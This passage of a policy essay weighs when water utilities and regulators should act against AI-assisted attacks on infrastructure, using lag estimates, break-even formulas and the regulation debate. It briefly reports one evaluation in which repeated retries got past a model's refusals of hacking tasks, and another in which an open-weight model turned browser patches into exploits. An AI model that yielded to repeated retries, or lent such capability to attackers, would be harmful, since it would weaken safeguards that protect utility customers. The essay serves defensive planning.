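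Few flaws are ever exploited, however. The number that attackers are known to have used equaled 1.4% of the number published in the first half of 2026, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026). *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026), also from VulnCheck, found that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws that researchers had discovered with AI tools. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the company, told Infosecurity Magazine that frontier models so far seem more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first (*Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*).

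This is good evidence against a flood of attacks in early 2026, but weaker evidence of what attackers do with AI. Most flaws labelled as AI discoveries are ones that somebody reported, and an attacker who finds a flaw with AI has no reason to report it. Attackers can also use AI on flaws that others have found. Epoch AI tested this in October with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in the browser's code before users receive the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A user only had to click once for the attack to work.

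Operators of operational technology rarely have enough time after a warning about a particular flaw to build safeguards. A plant therefore needs protections that work whichever flaw an attacker uses, such as a separate control network, before anyone announces the flaw.

### How soon a capability becomes freely available

A warning about a capability can come much earlier than a warning about a flaw. Dangerous abilities usually appear first in the best closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service. The developer can monitor customers, block some requests and close accounts. Those controls don't apply to open-weight models, so the time it takes for an open-weight model to gain the same ability is a rough measure of warning time.

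The UK AI Security Institute calls this lag between closed and open-weight models a preparation time for defenders. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated networks that a model has to attack from beginning to end. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as a closed model from February 2026 and matched one from November 2025 on the simulated networks. The lag was therefore four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025.

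One of the simulated networks has about 20 machines, and the full attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. It represents a company's office network, and nobody defends it during the attack. The results therefore apply mainly to the steps before an intruder reaches the control network. Safeguards did little to hinder the attacks. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, occasionally refused a task, but a few repeated attempts got past the refusals. A long run with it cost about $1.19, compared with $85 for the closed models it was tested against.

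CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, also found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, though still well behind the strongest closed American models. Z.ai's next version, GLM-5.3, has not clearly narrowed the gap. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

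For general ability, the lag is shorter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days between the first day a publicly available closed model had matched each open-weight model's score and the day that model's weights became public. Several leading releases were two to six months behind by this measure. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026.

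Public tests may overstate how capable open-weight models are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. If developers tune their models to the public tests, the longer estimate is more accurate.

The lag in months could also shrink if AI progress speeds up. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates from METR's data that open-weight models are about 4.4 months behind closed models in the length of tasks they can finish, and that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. Open-weight models are therefore 0.8 doublings behind. If they stayed 0.8 doublings behind while the doubling time for closed models fell to three months, the lag would fall to 2.4 months. But open-weight developers might not keep up. If they stayed 4.4 months behind, faster progress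 would leave the warning time unchanged and make each new open-weight model a bigger jump.

The actual warning time may be shorter or longer than any of these lags. It could be shorter because the attacker in Monterrey got past the controls on closed models, and a thief who copied a closed model's weights would not have to wait at all. It could be longer because attackers need some time to turn a newly available model into a working operation. Raschka notes that companies also have private models that reach a given score before the public ones do, and defenders would gain time if the companies disclosed what those models could do.

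### A safeguard that arrives sixteen months late

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which can find and exploit unknown flaws. We assume that an open-weight model can do the same eight months later, in May 2027. This lag is slightly longer than Epoch AI's estimate for hacking and at the low end of the range for private tests.

Assume also that a water utility starts to consider separating its control network from its office network on the day of Astra's release. It takes six months to decide and 18 months to build, so the separation is finished in September 2028, 16 months after the capability becomes freely available in May 2027. To be ready by then, the utility would have had to start in May 2025.

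None of these three numbers was measured on a real project. The table changes one or two of them at a time and gives all times in months.

| Changed assumption | Decision | Building | Warning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 18 | 8 | 16 late |
| Open-weight model comes sooner | 6 | 18 | 4 | 20 late |
| Open-weight model comes later | 6 | 18 | 10 | 14 late |
| Utility decides in a month | 1 | 18 | 8 | 11 late |
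| Utility waits for a rule that takes as long as the grid standards | 46 | 18 | 8 | 56 late |
| Smaller project | 6 | 6 | 8 | 4 late |
| Smaller project, decided in advance | 0 | 6 | 8 | 2 early |
| Warning comes a year before the closed model's release | 6 | 18 | 20 | 4 late |

The dispute over the open-weight lag matters little for a project of this size, because the utility would be more than a year late under any estimate from two to ten months. The lag does determine whether projects that take between about two and ten months are ready in time. For example, a six-month project that needs no further decision would be ready in time if the lag is eight months, but two months late if it is four.

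The wait for a rule is the most harmful delay. Even if legislators cannot make contractors work faster, they can shorten the decision process by years or pay utilities to start without a rule.

A late safeguard is still useful. The separated network would protect the plant for many years after September 2028, so the utility would lose only 16 months of protection. The utility could also start with its most dangerous connections and remove much of the risk in the first few weeks. If attackers took more than 16 months to make use of the open-weight model, the network would be ready in time. That seems optimistic, since the attacker in Monterrey was already using the leading closed models, but a town with nothing anyone wants to disrupt may be lucky enough to avoid an attack for a long time.

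### Whether anyone will heed a warning

The calculation assumes that the utility recognises the warning and acts on it the same day. Past warnings have often gone to waste.

In February 2011, cold weather disabled power plants in Texas and forced rolling blackouts. Federal investigators recommended that plant owners prepare their equipment for winter, but the state did not require it. A colder storm in February 2021 cut power to more than 4.5 million homes, and Texas counted 246 deaths. The legislature passed binding requirements within four months. Investigators had identified the right remedy ten years earlier, but the 2011 blackouts did not cause enough harm to make the state adopt it.

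A near-miss is sometimes enough to prompt new safeguards. In April 2013, gunmen damaged 17 transformers at a substation near San Jose, California, but grid operators rerouted power and prevented a blackout. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered a standard for the physical security of important substations in March 2014 and approved one that November, 19 months after the shooting. It didn't need a new law because Congress had given it the authority after the 2003 blackout.

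A near-miss can also be a false alarm. In February 2021, officials in Oldsmar, Florida, announced that someone had remotely raised the amount of lye being added to the town's water more than a hundredfold before an operator reversed the change. The incident became a standard example of the danger to water systems. Two years later, a former city manager said that an employee had probably caused it by mistake. Utilities had good reason to secure remote access anyway, but a costly rule justified only by this incident would probably have been based on an error.

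These four or five cases suggest that a regulator with existing powers can act on a near-miss, while one without them may be able to act only several years after deaths or a very large blackout. The cases are too few to establish a general law, and well-known disasters are more likely to be ones that led to change.

An AI-assisted attack is also an unreliable warning about AI models, because even if investigators can establish that AI wrote the attacker's tools, the weakness at the utility is easier to see and fix. The water attacks of 2026 led to calls for better-protected utilities. Those protections are sensible, but a legislator who is waiting for an attack to settle the case for model limits may wait through several. If attacks increase gradually, the public may also get used to them. A sudden attack on many utilities would be harder to ignore, but it would also occupy the engineers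 and officials needed to carry out the response.

Tests of AI models give better warning than disasters because they can reveal a capability before anyone uses it to do harm. However, OpenAI released Astra only 27 days after its first public warning about the model. That is enough time for a software company to search its own code, but a small utility might not have held a board meeting by then.

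*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposes ways for the US government to learn of dangerous capabilities sooner, including regular interviews with employees of AI companies and resident inspectors like those at nuclear plants. If inspectors had reported a capability like Astra's four months before its release, the warning in the example would have been 12 months instead of eight. The network separation would still not have been finished in time, but a six-month project could have been, even if the decision to start it took six months.

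### What has to start early

The longest lag estimate is ten months. Any safeguard that takes longer than that from decision to working protection has to be started before the capability appears, unless its owner accepts a period of exposure. These safeguards include separating networks at most utilities, obtaining spare transformers, replacing exposed controllers that no longer receive updates, hiring and training people who can run a plant by hand, and creating new legal powers. A legislature can act now to authorize a water regulator to issue emergency orders, without deciding what the orders will require.

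Short tasks, such as taking a controller off the public internet, can easily be done after a warning, but that isn't a reason to wait when hackers are already attacking such controllers.

Some measures fall between these and would be expensive or disruptive to keep in force all the time. A utility might cut all remote access to its controls, stop using an AI agent, or put extra staff on every shift. A government might restrict a closed model to approved defenders. Preparing such a measure means making the decision and doing the slow work in advance, so that only a short step remains after the warning. Wasil and colleagues recommend formal plans for specific AI emergencies, with triggers, clear responsibilities for each agency, and regular drills.

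A quick response to a warning works only if the slow preparation is already done. A utility can cut its remote connections within an hour, but its customers will keep their water only if trained staff can reach the pumps and run them, which a drill would test. Starting a large project early may still not be enough. If the utility in the example had made its decision and completed eight of the 18 months of building before the warning, it would still need ten more months and would finish two months late.

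The trigger should be something people can observe early, such as a closed model passing a hacking test, because waiting for an actual attack uses up most of the warning time. Suppose a prepared measure takes two months to switch on, and an open-weight equivalent follows four months after the release of a capable closed model. If the closed model's release is the trigger, the measure is ready two months before the open-weight model comes out, whereas waiting for the open-weight release leaves two months without the measure in place.

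The release of an open-weight model always comes too late to prompt limits on it. Any test that might justify withholding the weights has to take place before the developer publishes them, so the testers, the legal authority and the standard for a dangerous result all have to exist by then.

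## Calculating when early action is worth its cost

A utility that starts a safeguard before the warning has to pay for it without knowing whether the danger is real. Premise 4 is that the expected harm avoided exceeds this cost. A utility can fairly easily calculate how likely a serious AI-assisted attack on it would have to be for the safeguard to be worth buying, even though nobody can say precisely how likely such an attack is.

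### The break-even probability

A safeguard pays for itself on average once the yearly probability of the event reaches

yearly cost / (share of the loss prevented × size of the loss)

Suppose a water utility can pay $200,000 a year for a separate control network that would prevent, on average, 40% of the $50 million loss from a particular event. The network would save an average of $20 million each time the event occurs, so it breaks even if the event has a 1% chance of occurring each year. The manager then only has to judge whether the actual probability is above or below 1%. Sunstein (2024) recommends this kind of analysis to regulators who cannot quantify a rule's benefits, as long as they quantify what they can and acknowledge the rest.

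A city of 100,000 people would lose $50 million if each of them lost $100 a day for five days. In a town of 5,000, a week without water would cost $3.5 million at the same rate, and the break-even probability would rise to 14%. A town that size needs a cheaper safeguard. If the same protection cost $25,000 a year, the break-even probability would fall to 1.8%.

New York State officials expect new cybersecurity rules for water suppliers to cost larger ones as much as $5 million a year, according to The Record's *New York cyber regulations for water organizations to take effect in 2027*. An inventory of computers and controllers would cost smaller suppliers up to about $25,000 and larger ones up to about $135,000. A supplier that spent $5 million a year to prevent 40% of a $50 million loss would break even if the yearly probability of that loss were 25%. For a big city that could lose $1 billion,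 the break-even probability would be 1.25%.

Past attacks suggest that the average utility's risk is below 1%. The United States has roughly 50,000 community water systems, and CISA counted just over 100 exposed ones that hackers targeted in July 2026. That is about 0.2% of all systems in an unusually bad month, and most of the victims lost far less than $50 million. But the risk was higher for systems with exposed controllers. If one system in 20 has an exposed controller, hackers targeted about 4% of those. An average utility therefore needs some reason to expect worse attacks than in the past before it spends $200,000 a year, but past attacks are enough to justify cheap protection for a utility with an exposed controller.

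The break-even point may also differ for the utility and the public. If customers and local businesses bear $40 million of the loss and the utility bears $10 million, the utility breaks even at 5% and the public at 1%. Between those figures, the safeguard is worth buying but the utility has no financial reason to buy it, which is an argument for subsidizing or requiring it.

### Railways and pipelines

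In November 2024, TSA proposed cybersecurity rules for just under 300 transport operators, at an estimated cost of $308 million a year. It calculated how often the rules would have to prevent an incident of a given size to justify that cost, but did not try to estimate how many attacks they would prevent.

| Sector | Yearly cost | Loss per incident | Rules must prevent one every |
|---|---|---|---|
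| Freight rail | $98 million | $1 billion | 10 years |
| Freight rail | $98 million | $10 billion | 102 years |
| Passenger rail and transit | $126 million | $1 billion | 8 years |
| Passenger rail and transit | $126 million | $4 billion | 32 years |
| Pipelines | $84 million | $2 billion | 24 years |
| Pipelines | $84 million | $10 billion | 120 years |

The last column counts only the incidents that the rules prevent. Rules that stopped only 40% of $10 billion rail incidents would break even if such incidents would otherwise happen about once every 41 years.

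The loss estimates are the least certain. For freight rail, TSA relied on an estimate by the railroads' own trade association that a nationwide shutdown would cost more than $2 billion a day. At that rate, a $10 billion loss would require stopping every freight train in the country for up to five days, which an attack on one company would be unlikely to do. For pipelines, the agency assumed that a widespread disruption would cost $1 billion to $2 billion a day. The cost estimates are more certain, although the one for freight rail fell by a third, to $66 million, under different assumptions.

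TSA also considered a much smaller set of rules, costing about $12 million a year, that would have required operators to name a coordinator, identify their critical systems, report incidents and write a response plan. The agency rejected this option because its data from 2021 and 2022 showed that the industry was failing to take preventive measures on its own. The agency may well be right, but the break-even figures cover the whole package and don't show whether the other $296 million a year is well spent.

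The same problem can arise at a single utility. Suppose $20,000 of the $200,000 pays for closing remote connections and replacing weak passwords, which prevents 25% of the loss, and the other $180,000 prevents another 15%. The first part breaks even at an annual probability of 0.16% and the second at 2.4%. If the true probability is 1%, the utility should buy only the first part, even though the whole package appears to break even.

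### When it pays to wait

Even if a safeguard is worth its cost, postponing it can be better when a utility will soon know more about the threat. Suppose the threat is real with probability q, and the utility can either pay C for the safeguard now or wait a year and find out whether the threat is real.

If the utility acts now and the threat turns out not to be real, it has wasted C. The average waste is C(1 − q). If it waits, it avoids that waste but spends a year without protection. The delay does harm only if the threat is real and the event happens during that year, which has probability h if the threat is real. The utility then loses the share r of the loss L that the safeguard would have prevented. Acting now is therefore better when

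C(1 − q) < q × h × r × L

With q = 0.3, h = 0.1, r = 0.4 and L = $50 million, the right side is $600,000. Dividing by 0.7 gives a limit of about $0.86 million for C. A $500,000 safeguard is worth buying now because the average waste is $350,000, which is less than $600,000. For a $2 million safeguard, the average waste is $1.4 million, so the utility should wait.

That $2 million could be the price of the control network from the first example, which the utility would buy at the start and use for ten years. The yearly probability of the event, q × h, is 3%, three times the break-even probability. The network is a good investment, but waiting a year is better. If the utility could rent the same protection for $200,000 a year and cancel at any time, it should start at once, because it would risk wasting only one year's rent.

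This reasoning depends heavily on the assumption that waiting a year settles the question. If it does so only with probability k, and the utility otherwise builds the network anyway, waiting saves k × C(1 − q) on average. For the $2 million network, waiting is better only if k is above about 43%. A year without disruptive attacks might settle very little, since hackers who have already broken in may be waiting for a crisis. Testing whether AI can operate a copy of the utility's control system might be much more informative.

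If the network takes 18 months to build, postponing the start by a year leaves the plant exposed for an extra year, beginning 18 months from now. h should be estimated for that extra year. AI models will probably be more capable by then, so an estimate based on this year's attacks may be too low.

The utility can also do part of the work early. Suppose $200,000 of the $2 million pays for a survey and design, and doing these now would shorten the later exposure by six months. The average waste is $140,000. If the chance of the event in those six months is 5% when the threat is real, the average loss avoided is $300,000. The utility should therefore pay for the survey and design now, even though it should wait to build the network.

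Most operator protections would be useful even without the AI threat, so only the part of C that would be wasted without that threat belongs on the left side of the formula. This makes it easier to justify buying the protections early.

### Option value

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out the theory behind this in 1974. Arrow and Fisher considered a wild area that a developer wants to build on. Suppose that development is worth 60, and that the untouched land will turn out to be worth either 100 or nothing, with equal probability. Its average value is 50, so a planner who had to choose today would develop it. But if the planner can find out the land's value next year, waiting is worth 80 on average, because half the time the planner keeps land worth 100 and half the time develops it for 60. Waiting is better as long as the delay costs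 less than 20.

The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn, but the planner need not be risk-averse. The same idea explains why a company might postpone building a profitable factory. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) discusses how the investment and environmental theories are related.

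Both sides of the argument about AI use this theory. *The Value of Waiting*, from the American think tank AEI, applies it to new AI laws, which it says can lock in mistakes. *Radical Optionality* uses a similar argument for building governments' capacity to regulate AI now, so that they can act later if they need to. They can both be right because acting early and waiting can each have irreversible consequences. A utility that acts early cannot get back the money it spent on a network, and a legislature may find it hard to repeal a rule once companies have organised their business around it. But deaths that result from waiting cannot be undone either, and a utility may wait years for a replacement transformer.

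Sunstein (2010) points out in *Irreversibility* that every loss is irreversible in some sense, because time only moves forward, so it is more useful to ask how hard it would be to return to something like the earlier situation. A law that expires after three years unless the legislature renews it is easier to undo than a permanent one. Delaying the release of an AI model by three months deprives its users of three months of benefits, but publishing its weights removes any chance of withdrawing it. In such cases option value favours the delay, provided that someone uses the time to test the model.

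### Adopting a technology that may do lasting damage

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies similar reasoning to AI adoption across a whole economy. Each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to be dangerous, some sectors that use it will be unable to switch back. People become more confident that it is safe as time passes without a disaster.

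A sector should switch when

this year's gain > μ × λ × η × loss

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would occur if it is, and η is the probability that the sector cannot switch back. The loss is the present value of all the future output and damage at stake if the sector cannot switch back.

In the example, μ starts at 20%, λ is 5% and η is 50%, so a sector should switch once its gain exceeds 0.5% of the loss. The old technology grows by 2% a year, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. Faster progress slows adoption because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and because a short delay matters less when the benefits will keep growing for a long time.

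These periods depend more on the chosen numbers than on anything known about AI. The example discounts the future by 4% a year, so damage that grows by 3.8% a year forever hardly shrinks when converted into today's money. In the most dangerous sector, the loss at the start is worth about 336 years of output with 2.6% growth, and 2,050 years with 3.8%. Learning is also slow, since 20 years without a disaster reduce μ only from 20% to about 8%. When damage is smaller than the technology's output, the result reverses and faster growth leads to faster adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman call the paper a first attempt and urge caution in interpreting it.

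The more useful result for infrastructure is that a regulator can improve on companies' own choices by letting low-risk sectors adopt freely and making high-risk ones wait. Left alone, companies adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage, and the sectors most dangerous to the public are not always the most dangerous to the companies in them. A utility could also stage adoption internally, using AI for billing years before it lets an AI agent control pumps. The model is less useful for judging attacks because, in it, only sectors that use the technology suffer damage, whereas a hacker using AI can cut off the water in a town that uses none.

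*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) questions the assumption that people learn about AI's dangers by waiting. If harm becomes visible only through use, they learn nothing by delaying. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, does damage of 4 in each if it is harmful, and can be withdrawn after the first. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile only if the probability of harm is below 25%. If full use in the first period reveals whether AI is harmful, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first, adoption is worthwhile up to a probability of about 39%. The case for learning through use is much weaker when adoption is irreversible, though even a pessimist may want a small trial.

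Utilities can learn from both laboratory tests and limited use. Laboratory tests can show, without putting a real town at risk, whether a model can attack a controller. But it may take months of use to learn whether operators gradually stop checking an AI assistant's advice. A trial at one plant with trained staff and working manual controls would keep any damage small and the decision to use the assistant reversible.

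In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine the two kinds of learning. They propose a cap on how much a developer may scale up a technology in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. They prove that such a cap gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the developer has learned or exactly what the developer wants. If the developer chooses to go more slowly than the cap allows, society does at least as well. But to set the cap, the regulator has to know how it would scale up the technology itself and have a measure of scale that developers can't easily game.

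### The precautionary principle

Some people prefer not to base such decisions on probabilities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes two well-known alternatives. The Rio Declaration of 1992 states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread statement of 1998 goes further, calling for precautions whenever an activity threatens harm, even if science has not fully established cause and effect.

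The Rio version is compatible with the formulas above, since it requires measures to be cost-effective and the formulas don't require certainty. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, calls weak versions like this sensible. The strong versions require regulation even without evidence that significant harm is likely, and put the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that these lead "in no directions at all", because regulation and inaction both create risks, so the principle forbids both. A strong principle would stop a utility both from installing an AI tool that might fail and from removing one that might be preventing failures.

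The break-even calculation can include the risks of the precaution itself. If security updates have a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 million outage, that adds $100,000 to their yearly cost. In the utility example, the total rises to $300,000 and the break-even probability to 1.5%.

Sunstein supports some forms of precaution. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) recommends paying to keep the option of preventing irreversible harm later when regulators don't know how large or likely the harm is. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) also supports special precautions against the worst outcomes. People sometimes underestimate how much a catastrophe adds to the expected loss, and politicians tend to delay when the costs come now and the benefits much later. A month-long regional blackout caused by AI is a case of uncertainty rather than risk, because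 its probability is unknown. That is a reason for some extra caution, but it doesn't determine how much to pay.

### Where the calculation breaks down

Very small probabilities of enormous losses can overwhelm everything else in the calculation. If someone puts the yearly chance of a $1,000 trillion AI disaster at one in a million, the average loss is $1 billion a year, more than three times the cost of all the rules TSA proposed. If someone else puts the chance at one in a billion, the average loss is $1 million a year. No evidence about infrastructure can show which estimate is closer, yet the choice between them would decide almost any policy. Opponents of early action can do the same thing by imagining a catastrophe that only more advanced AI could prevent.

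Extreme disasters belong in the calculation because they may be the most important reason to act, but a sensible first step is to calculate without them. If a safeguard is already worth its cost, as many operator protections are, the dispute about extreme disasters doesn't affect the decision. If the case depends entirely on them, as it might for a halt to AI development, its supporters should say so and explain how the disaster would happen.

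Unlike storms, attackers respond to safeguards. If half of the attacks that one utility prevents move to a similar utility nearby, the first utility still prevents 40% of its own loss, but the net saving to the public is only 20% of that loss. This doubles the public's break-even probability from 1% to 2%. Attackers may also learn to get around a safeguard. If its effect starts at 40% and falls by a quarter each year, it averages about 24% over five years, which raises the break-even probability from 1% to 1.6%.

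Finally, utilities that share a supplier may fail together. If 20 of them did, and a shortage of repair crews doubled the damage at each, the total loss would be $2 billion instead of $1 billion. If each utility spent $200,000 a year on a safeguard and together they prevented 40% of that loss, the spending would break even at a 0.5% yearly chance of such a failure. A utility that assumed it would fail alone would calculate a break-even chance of 1%, and might wrongly decide against the safeguard. But if only one of the 20 paid for the safeguard, it might achieve little if attackers could still get in through the supplier. TSA made a similar point about railways, where a failure at a small connecting line can disrupt the large companies that depend on it.

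### Which inputs decide the result

The table changes one input of the utility example at a time. The waiting limit is the highest one-off cost at which acting now is better than waiting a year for a definite answer.

| Changed input | Break-even probability | Waiting limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | $0.86 million |
| Loss of $10 million | 5% | $0.17 million |
| Loss of $500 million | 0.1% | $8.6 million |
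| 10% of the loss prevented | 4% | $0.21 million |
| 80% of the loss prevented | 0.5% | $1.7 million |
| Yearly cost of $50,000 | 0.25% | No change |
| Yearly cost of $1 million | 5% | No change |
| 1% chance of the event during the delay | No change | $0.09 million |
| 30% chance of the event during the delay | No change | $2.6 million |
| 10% chance that the threat is real | No change | $0.22 million |
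| 60% chance that the threat is real | No change | $3 million |
| 90% chance that the threat is real | No change | $18 million |

In every row, a one-off measure that costs $50,000 is worth buying now and a $20 million project is worth postponing. People who disagree about AI can therefore still agree to buy many cheap protections now and to postpone some very expensive ones. But changing two inputs at once can alter this. With a $10 million loss and a 1% chance of the event during the delay, the waiting limit falls to about $17,000.

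For projects between those extremes, the size of the loss and the two probabilities matter most. The probability that the threat is real matters especially when it is already high, because little is left to learn. The utility can get a fairly good cost estimate from contractors. It can also learn a lot about the size of the loss and the share prevented by running a drill to see how long its staff can keep the water running by hand. The probability of an attack is much harder to measure, and a small-town utility cannot estimate it without information from governments and AI developers.

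## The case against regulating too early

A legislature that writes rules for a new technology often can't tell what they will achieve and may find them hard to repeal, whereas a utility that pays for a separate control network knows roughly what it will get. Critics of early regulation give five main reasons for waiting: rules written too soon aim at the wrong thing, society has time to adapt, policy should follow evidence, regulation lets China take the lead, and emergency controls outlast the emergency while small organisations bear the heaviest burden. Most of these critics have AI companies in mind, not water utilities, so even a sound argument may have little relevance to a utility's control systems.

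### Rules that aim at the wrong thing

In 1980 David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University in England, described a dilemma. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody can predict its effects. By the time the effects are clear, businesses and customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. People who want to wait before regulating still cite the difficulty of prediction, while those who want to regulate early cite the difficulty of making changes later. Utilities faced the latter difficulty after connecting controllers to the internet. Keeping them offline would have cost little in the 1990s, but many utilities now have to rebuild networks and replace equipment to undo the connections.

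Thierer (2014) argues in *Permissionless Innovation* that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that anyone who wants to restrict one in advance should have to prove the need for it. Thierer's main example is also the internet. The US government prohibited commercial use until 1989, and the officials responsible probably couldn't imagine what the ban was preventing. This kind of loss is easy to overlook because people don't miss a product that a rule kept from being made. Thierer also warns that panics over imaginary dangers distract people from serious ones.

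Forecasting is hard even for technologies simpler than AI. Winter and Bullock note in *Radical Optionality* that forecasters underestimated the growth of solar power for more than a decade. Both expect AI to be unusually difficult to regulate well. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argues that nobody will truly understand the effects of advanced AI until someone has built it, so governments should not rush to regulate it.

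This is too pessimistic, at least for hacking. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra before release and learned that it could find and exploit unknown flaws. A government can learn a lot about a model after it is built and before it is released.

Trial and error works best when each error stays small. In Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer says that early planes, trains and cars were very risky and became safer only because people learned from failures. But a plane crash doesn't stop other planes from flying, whereas a fault in an AI system shared by 20 utilities could shut down all 20. Aviation also became safe under one of the strictest approval systems in any industry.

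Thierer would accept restrictions if someone made a compelling case that an invention would cause serious harm. Reason describes this exception as covering harm that is irreversible, immediate and catastrophic. Elsewhere, Thierer asks for clear evidence of "actual, not merely hypothetical, harm". Exposed water controllers meet that standard, because hackers used them to cut water pressure in the summer of 2026. Disconnecting them doesn't stop anyone from inventing anything, so his argument gives little reason to oppose it. It is harder to say whether a hacking test makes a compelling case for restricting a model.

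### A test case in Europe

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, more than a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared. The Act lists some AI systems as high-risk, including those that providers intend as safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep technical records, make human oversight possible, and achieve adequate accuracy and cybersecurity. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026.

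The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk AI will now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. For high-risk AI inside products that already have their own EU safety rules, the deadline moved back a year, to August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the change to delays in technical standards and national authorities, and to higher compliance costs than expected. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, so companies that had prepared on time had spent money earlier than they needed to.

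The missing standards matter because a supplier that follows them is legally presumed to have complied. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies in 2023 to finish the standards by April 2025, but they missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. By 21 October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

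Part of this history supports the critics' case. The 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, which now worry people most, and legislators had to add one during the negotiations. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the latest changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly provide more time.

But the infrastructure category survived the arrival of ChatGPT almost unchanged, because it depends on what the AI does at the plant, not how it works. The timetable failed. The Commission had suggested starting the duties once standards and guidance were ready, with fixed dates only as a backstop, but Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates. The new deadline falls more than six and a half years after the proposal. If drafting a law, writing its standards and setting up its inspectors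 takes that long, a legislature that starts after a serious failure will be very late.

The rules are also narrower than the phrase "critical infrastructure" suggests. The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk gives examples based on draft guidelines:

| AI system | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Pressure sensor in a drinking-water network | Yes |
| Detection of grid anomalies to support decisions on load or shutdown | Yes |
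| Control of traffic lights | Yes |
| Forecasts of electricity demand | No |
| Maintenance predictions for a gas pipeline | No |
| Warnings of a coming power outage | No |
| Cybersecurity monitoring of a grid's communication network | No |

A tool that forecasts short-term grid imbalances is also outside the category because its link to harm is not direct enough, although the Service Desk accepts that its errors could affect grid stability. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, describes the category as a narrow gateway because a system has to meet several conditions at once. An assistant that recommends switching actions to a tired operator could fall inside or outside the category.

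Leaving out cybersecurity tools is probably sensible, since extra paperwork would slow down defenders. But these provisions don't address a hacker who uses AI to attack a water utility that doesn't use AI itself. They address the failure of a utility's own AI, which is the least documented of the three routes to harm.

Under the transition rules, a supplier that sells the first unit of a design before the duties start can keep selling that design without meeting them, as long as it makes no significant change. (The original Act gave systems intended for public authorities until August 2030 to comply, a deadline that may apply to some municipal utilities.) Industrial components last so long that a design first sold in November 2027 could still be in use in the 2040s. Each month of delay exempts more such designs, which is the second half of Collingridge's dilemma.

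Early limits on AI models may fit the technology badly or soon become outdated. Carpenter (2024) warned in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that simply copying drug licensing would be a poor fit for the risks of frontier AI. A drug stays the same after approval, whereas developers may update a model's weights almost every week, according to Ball (2025) in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Ball adds that several legal thresholds written before developers began training models to reason at length would have missed the first such models, even though those models were plainly at the frontier.

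### Slow adoption and resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to change society over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electric motors because they first had to reorganise their buildings and work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because managers and regulators there demand more proof.

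Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments have time to build resilience, meaning the ability to absorb harm and recover from it. They are sceptical of trying to keep powerful models away from dangerous people, because such controls are hard to enforce and because many users would depend on the same few systems if only a few companies were allowed to offer advanced AI. They would put most defences against misuse where the attack arrives. An email filter, for example, stops a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI wrote it.

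Utilities in 2026 behaved much as this account predicts. The Australian organisations that researchers interviewed were adopting frontier AI cautiously and under tight control. AI also did far worse at ordinary office work than its test scores implied.

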